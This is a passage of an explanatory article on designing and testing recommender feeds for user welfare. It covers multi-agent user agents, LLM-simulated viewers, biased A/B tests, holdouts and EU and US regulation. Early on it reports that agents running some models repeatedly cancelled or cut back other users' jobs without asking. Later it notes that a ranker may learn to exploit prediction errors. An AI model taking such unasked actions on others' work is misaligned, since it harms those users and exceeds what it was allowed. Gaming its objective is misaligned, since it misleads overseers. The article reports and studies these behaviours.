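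Separate agents did worse than the coordinator in every setting, even when they could send each other messages. With Claude Opus 5, they achieved 30% of the best possible value from the computing budget, compared with 64% for the coordinator. At the clinic, they found timely appointments for 70.5% of urgent patients while rebooking the patients they displaced, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

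The causes varied. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four users to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running some other models repeatedly cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking. In group orders, agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often paid before reading it.

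Paliskara and colleagues found remedies for several of these failures. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 orders and bookings, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate to 95.3%, higher than the coordinator's. For the computing budget, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator once they had a lead agent told to maximise total value. But each remedy worked in a particular setting, and user agents from different companies may have no common lead or shared rules.

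None of these settings is a recommender, and one person watching a video doesn't use it up for anyone else. But creators may quit if too few people watch their work. In the eight-user example by Boutilier and colleagues, separate agents that each picked the best match for their own user would leave the second creator with too few viewers to continue, and three users would end up with content they like much less. New videos could also get too few viewers if every agent waited for someone else's user to try them first.

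A platform can avoid this because it already coordinates everyone's recommendations. But a platform has its own interests, unlike the coordinator in the experiments. Users could keep their own agents and still share some of the burden if each agent accepted a small quota of new or little-watched videos, with a limit its user could see and change. The quota would work only if enough agents adopted it, since each user would do slightly better by opting out.

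## Testing a redesigned feed and holding it to its objective

Suppose a platform has redesigned its feed to maximise the share of views that people say were worth their time, while keeping watch time above a set minimum. Before launch, it needs evidence that the new feed achieves this with real viewers and doesn't drive away the creators those viewers depend on. Simulation comes first because it is the cheapest test and puts no users at risk.

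### Simulated viewers

*On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Agent4Rec, a simulator in which 1,000 language-model agents play the users. Each agent is based on a real person's record on a site such as MovieLens, where people rate films. A language model summarises the person's tastes from 25 items in the record. The record also sets three traits: activity (how much the person watches and rates), conformity (how closely their ratings follow the average) and diversity (how many genres they choose).

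The recommender shows the agent four films per page. The agent decides which to watch, rates them, and stores in its memory what it saw and how satisfied and tired it felt. It then leaves or asks for another page, up to five. When it leaves, it scores the recommender from 1 to 10 and explains the score.

Agent4Rec's agents rated random recommendations 2.93, popular films 3.42 and three standard algorithms between 3.75 and 3.85, which is the order most researchers would expect. The simulator also reproduced a filter bubble, as a recommender retrained on the agents' choices over four rounds recommended fewer genres. Both patterns were already known, so they show that the simulator can reproduce familiar results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

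A harder test gave each agent 20 films and asked which ones the real person had watched. When the person had watched ten of them, 69% of the agents' picks were right. When the person had watched only two, this fell to 21%, because the agents kept picking about as many films as before. Their overall accuracy was still 62%, but rejecting every film would have scored 90%. Simulated viewers like these are poor at judging when a feed should recommend nothing.

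Ranganathan and colleagues suggest using Agent4Rec to try out different incentives for a feed's agents. This is risky if the simulator itself favours some incentives. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, took agents with low activity, changed only that trait to high, and recorded their satisfaction with good and bad lists of films:

| Agent4Rec users | Half the films suit the user | One film in ten suits the user |
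|---|---|---|
| Low activity | 3.18 | 3.06 |
| Same users, activity set to high | 7.44 | 6.51 |

The activity setting mattered far more than the films, so a platform that modelled its simulation on its heaviest users could get a high satisfaction score for almost any feed. Among real MovieLens users, though, the more active ones give lower ratings on average. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by telling the agent how well each page matches the person's past choices before it decides whether to continue.

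### Comparing simulations with live tests

*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. Its simulator gives each agent a daily schedule, so the agent looks for recommendations at a particular time and for a reason. When the researchers replayed 55 past experiments from a food platform, the simulated results tracked the real ones better than earlier simulators' results did. Settings chosen with the simulator also raised engagement when the researchers deployed them. However, the 55 experiments measured how many pages people visited, and a simulator that predicts this well may still fail to predict whether the visits were worthwhile.

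Predicting individual actions well doesn't guarantee a good estimate of a redesign's effect either. *AlignUSER* (2026) reports that its trained simulator reproduced 51% of users' actions, compared with 23% for Agent4Rec. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) had eight simulators replay an experiment in which a large shopping platform compared two rankings. All eight correctly predicted which ranking would get more clicks, but their estimates ranged from 0.004 to 2.15 times the real difference. AlignUSER's method, applied to a smaller model, recovered only 2% of the difference. Two GPT-6 models overestimated it, and the researchers' own simulator came closest, at 0.71 times the real value.

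A platform can correct such errors if it has results from real people. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) found that raw language-model answers recovered 39% of the human effect in an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy. They closed the gap by learning how the model's answers related to people's responses and adjusting for it. This works only if the simulated answer captures everything through which the change affects people, and if the relationship between simulated and real answers is the same in the new test. For a truly new feed, nobody can confirm either condition without asking people, so a test on language models is, in Persson and colleagues' words, "correct only by assumption".

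Checking that several models agree is weaker protection against error than it seems. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six models' survey answters with those of people in 12 countries and found that the models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Much of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in comparisons between two countries. Comparing two feeds might likewise cancel an error that affects both equally, such as a tendency to give high ratings, but it wouldn't cancel one that favours one feed, such as a tendency to overrate items with flattering titles.

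Simulation is good enough to find broken designs and decide which candidates to test first, but the decision to launch should be based on how real people respond.

### How ordinary live experiments mislead

The usual live experiment gives the new feed to randomly chosen users and compares them with everyone else. This misses most of the effect on creators. Suppose a pottery creator needs 15 viewers a day to keep posting. The old feed brings 10, and the redesign would bring 20. If the platform tests the redesign on 10% of users, the creator gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 viewers and quits, although they would have stayed after a full launch. Even if the creator made more videos in response, both groups would see them, so the comparison would not show the benefit.

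Randomising creators instead causes a different problem, because the two groups compete for the same viewers. Suppose a new ranking boosts half of all creators in a test with 1,000 views, 500 by keen viewers and 500 by casual ones. Under the old ranking, keen viewers call 60% of their views worthwhile and casual viewers 20%. The new ranking chooses slightly worse videos, so the figures fall to 57% and 19%. But it boosts videos most strongly for keen viewers:

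| | Creators under the new ranking | Creators under the old ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Views by keen viewers | 360 | 140 |
| Views by casual viewers | 200 | 300 |
| Worthwhile views | 243 | 144 |
| Worthwhile share | 43% | 33% |

Launching the new ranking for everyone would reduce worthwhile views from 400 to 380, or by 5%, even though the test appears to show a 69% increase. The boosted creators did better only because they took views from the other creators, especially views by people who are easy to please. Comparing the share of views that are worthwhile corrects for the number of views but not for the mix of viewers, so it still makes the new ranking look better than the old one.

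In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) assigned half the promoted videos on Weixin Channels, a large Chinese short-video platform, to a new algorithm. Those videos received 56% of the exposure. On one outcome, the standard comparison showed a significant benefit, but a cleaner experiment showed significant harm.

They also propose a way to correct the standard estimate. One model learns how the algorithm chooses among competing videos, and another predicts how viewers respond. Together, the models estimate what would happen if all creators were under the new algorithm, and if all were under the old one. The corrected estimates were close to those of the cleaner experiment on all three outcomes. But the method assumes the supply of videos stays the same, so it can't show whether the new algorithm would lead creators to make better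 videos or quit.

### Separate markets and long holdouts

The cleaner experiment was two-sided, like the three-week test by Yao and colleagues. Users saw only videos by creators in their own group, so creators in different groups did not compete. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a similar test that tracked measures for both users and creators, including the number of creators active each day.

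Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Isolation* that separation reduced both viewing and posting at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They gave two groups of viewers the same algorithm but let one see new content from 70% of creators and the other from only 10%. The 10% group spent 12.3% less time on new content and finished 19.0% fewer stories. Creators whose potential audience shrank in the same way posted 2.4% less.

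The likely reason is that the best match in a small catalogue is usually worse than the best match in a large one. If the catalogue shrinks to a fraction $p$ of its size, Shen and colleagues estimate the loss as

$$L(p) = 1 - p^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is smaller when a few videos are far better matches than the rest. They put $\alpha$ at 14.9 for viewing time. To keep the loss below 5%, each group would need $0.95^{14.9}$, or 47%, of all users and creators, so a single experiment would take up almost the whole platform. For finished stories, $\alpha$ is 9.2 and each group would need 62%, which is impossible with two groups. The formula also underestimates the loss in very small groups.

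Most of this loss cancels out when both groups are equally small. But the platform then learns how the redesign works with a small catalogue, which could be misleading if the redesign is meant to help people find rare content. Shen and colleagues recommend deciding on a tolerable loss in advance and running a trial with identical feeds to see how large the groups must be. If no group size keeps the loss within that limit, a platform can separate clusters of users and creators who rarely interact with anyone outside their cluster, or switch the whole market back and forth between the two feeds. Switching is better for measuring quick reactions than creators' decisions about what to make next month.

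Some effects take longer to appear than any of these tests last. Facebook's removal of quality signals seemed to help activity after a month but hurt it after two years. A platform can detect such reversals by keeping a small random group, called a holdout, on the old feed after launch. It should count everyone it assigned, including people who have left, because those who remain are probably more satisfied. It should also assign some new users to the holdout from their first day, because in the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off for existing users didn't undo its earlier influence on whom they followed.

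In an ordinary holdout, users who keep the old feed still see videos that creators made for the new one. To measure the long-run effect on creators, the platform would have to give some holdout users a separate group of creators, which would leave those users with fewer videos to choose from.

### What to decide before the test

A team that chooses its criteria after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the redesign meets. The thresholds below are invented, but a platform should write down something equally specific:

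| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Welfare measure | Share of randomly chosen views that people call worth their time, averaged per person |
| Required gain | At least 1 percentage point |
| Acceptable loss of engagement | Watch time falls by no more than 3% |
| Harm limits | The welfare measure falls by no more than 1 point among teenagers, new users or the heaviest 5% of users |
| Limit for creators | The number of active small creators falls by no more than 2% |
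| Duration | Three months, then a holdout for a year |
| Reason to reverse the launch | The holdout scores higher on the welfare measure in two quarterly checks in a row |

The limits should apply to the whole 95% interval. Suppose watch time falls by 2%. If the interval runs from a fall of 2.6% to a fall of 1.4%, the redesign is within the 3% limit. If it runs from a fall of 4% to no change, the result is unresolved and the test should continue. Zerhoudi uses the same rule for simulated survey results and leaves about half of the comparisons unresolved.

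Harm limits work best for a few groups chosen in advance. If a platform checks 20 separate groups at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when the redesign harms nobody. Frequent false alarms may also lead the team to dismiss real ones. If a group that wasn't chosen in advance seems worse off, the platform can repeat the test on new users from that group.

The company should also decide who can reverse the launch, because managers whose bonuses depend on watch time have a reason to call a bad survey result inconclusive.

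### Warning signs after launch

The clearest warning sign is watch time rising while survey scores fall, because the longer sessions may come from content that is hard to stop watching. Another is a gap between predicted and real survey answers. If the predicted share of worthwhile views rises from 62% to 68% while the real share stays at 62%, the ranker has probably learned to exploit errors in the predictions. The platform should also track how many people answer, since a score can rise because dissatisfied users stop responding.

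In a multi-agent feed, one agent can gain influence without anyone changing its weight, because the agents continue to learn and one whose scores become more extreme will affect the order more. The platform can measure this by regularly rerunning a sample of requests with one agent's scores replaced by their average. If this changes one of the six videos shown in January and three of six in June, the agent's influence has tripled, and the team should find out why, even if the survey scores haven't changed yet.

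### Whether serving users pays

A company will be more willing to keep a welfare objective if it makes money. The usual argument is that satisfied users stay longer. Suppose a redesign cuts monthly revenue per user by 3% but raises monthly retention from 95% to 95.2%. The average user then stays for 1/0.048 = 20.8 months instead of 20, and lifetime revenue per user rises by 1%. Over the first year, though, revenue falls by 2%, so a manager with an annual target would see a loss in a redesign that is profitable for a long-term owner.

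Some evidence supports the argument. Kuaishou raised both reported satisfaction and time spent in its app, and YouTube's watch time recovered within three months after it ranked "trashy" videos lower. But companies are more likely to launch and describe changes that helped both users and the platform, so these cases don't show how often their interests coincide.

There are also reasons to expect conflict. A dominant platform, or one that all of a user's friends are on, can make its feed much worse before many users leave, because they have no better alternative. Some benefits, such as less hostility between political parties, also go mainly to society rather than to the user, so a company would gain little by paying for them.

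*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) uses a toy model to show how a recommender can benefit from users' dissatisfaction. Simulated people play a game in which they can cooperate or cheat, and they look for a new contact when their current one cheats. A recommender that suggests cheaters gets many more requests than one that suggests cooperators, because users matched with cooperators soon have no reason to ask again. Recommenders trained to maximise requests usually led to worse outcomes than those trained to promote cooperation, though not always. Competition between recommenders generally improved outcomes. The link between dissatisfaction and engagement is built into the model's rules, so the results can't show how strong that link is on real platforms.

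### What the law requires

If improving welfare isn't profitable, a company may still pursue it because of legal duties. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes the broadest ones, with extra duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain their main ranking criteria, and Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but neither article specifies what a platform should maximise. A company could state that it ranks by expected watch time and offer a list of popular videos as the alternative.

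Articles 34 and 35, on systemic risk, go further. They require the largest platforms to assess at least once a year whether their services, including their recommenders, cause certain harms, and to take reasonable measures against them. The harms include serious damage to people's physical and mental well-being. A platform must also assess these risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them, which could include a redesigned feed. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit, which the platform pays for. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

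The Commission has used these powers against addictive design. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a programme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. The Commission said TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of compulsive use, and it suggested introducing effective breaks and changing the recommender. A preliminary finding doesn't settle a case, because the company can still reply or offer commitments.

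Private groups can also go to court. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom in a case against Meta. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling, but then switched them back to the profiled one. The court ordered Meta to preserve the user's choice.

American laws of this kind mainly protect minors. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts showing minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent, meaning feeds that select content based on a user's data or behaviour. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand but blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, is similar, and the state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025. A platform can comply with such laws by giving minors a chronological feed, without changing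 what it maximises for adults.

Lawsuits over injuries can make harmful design expensive. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The verdict doesn't specify how to rank videos, but if many similar claims succeed, ignoring evidence of compulsive use will become more expensive, and a company's own test results could become evidence of what it knew. Companies would then have a reason to act on their results, but also a reason not to run the tests. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks partly counters the second incentive, because a platform can't meet that duty by leaving the risks unexamined.
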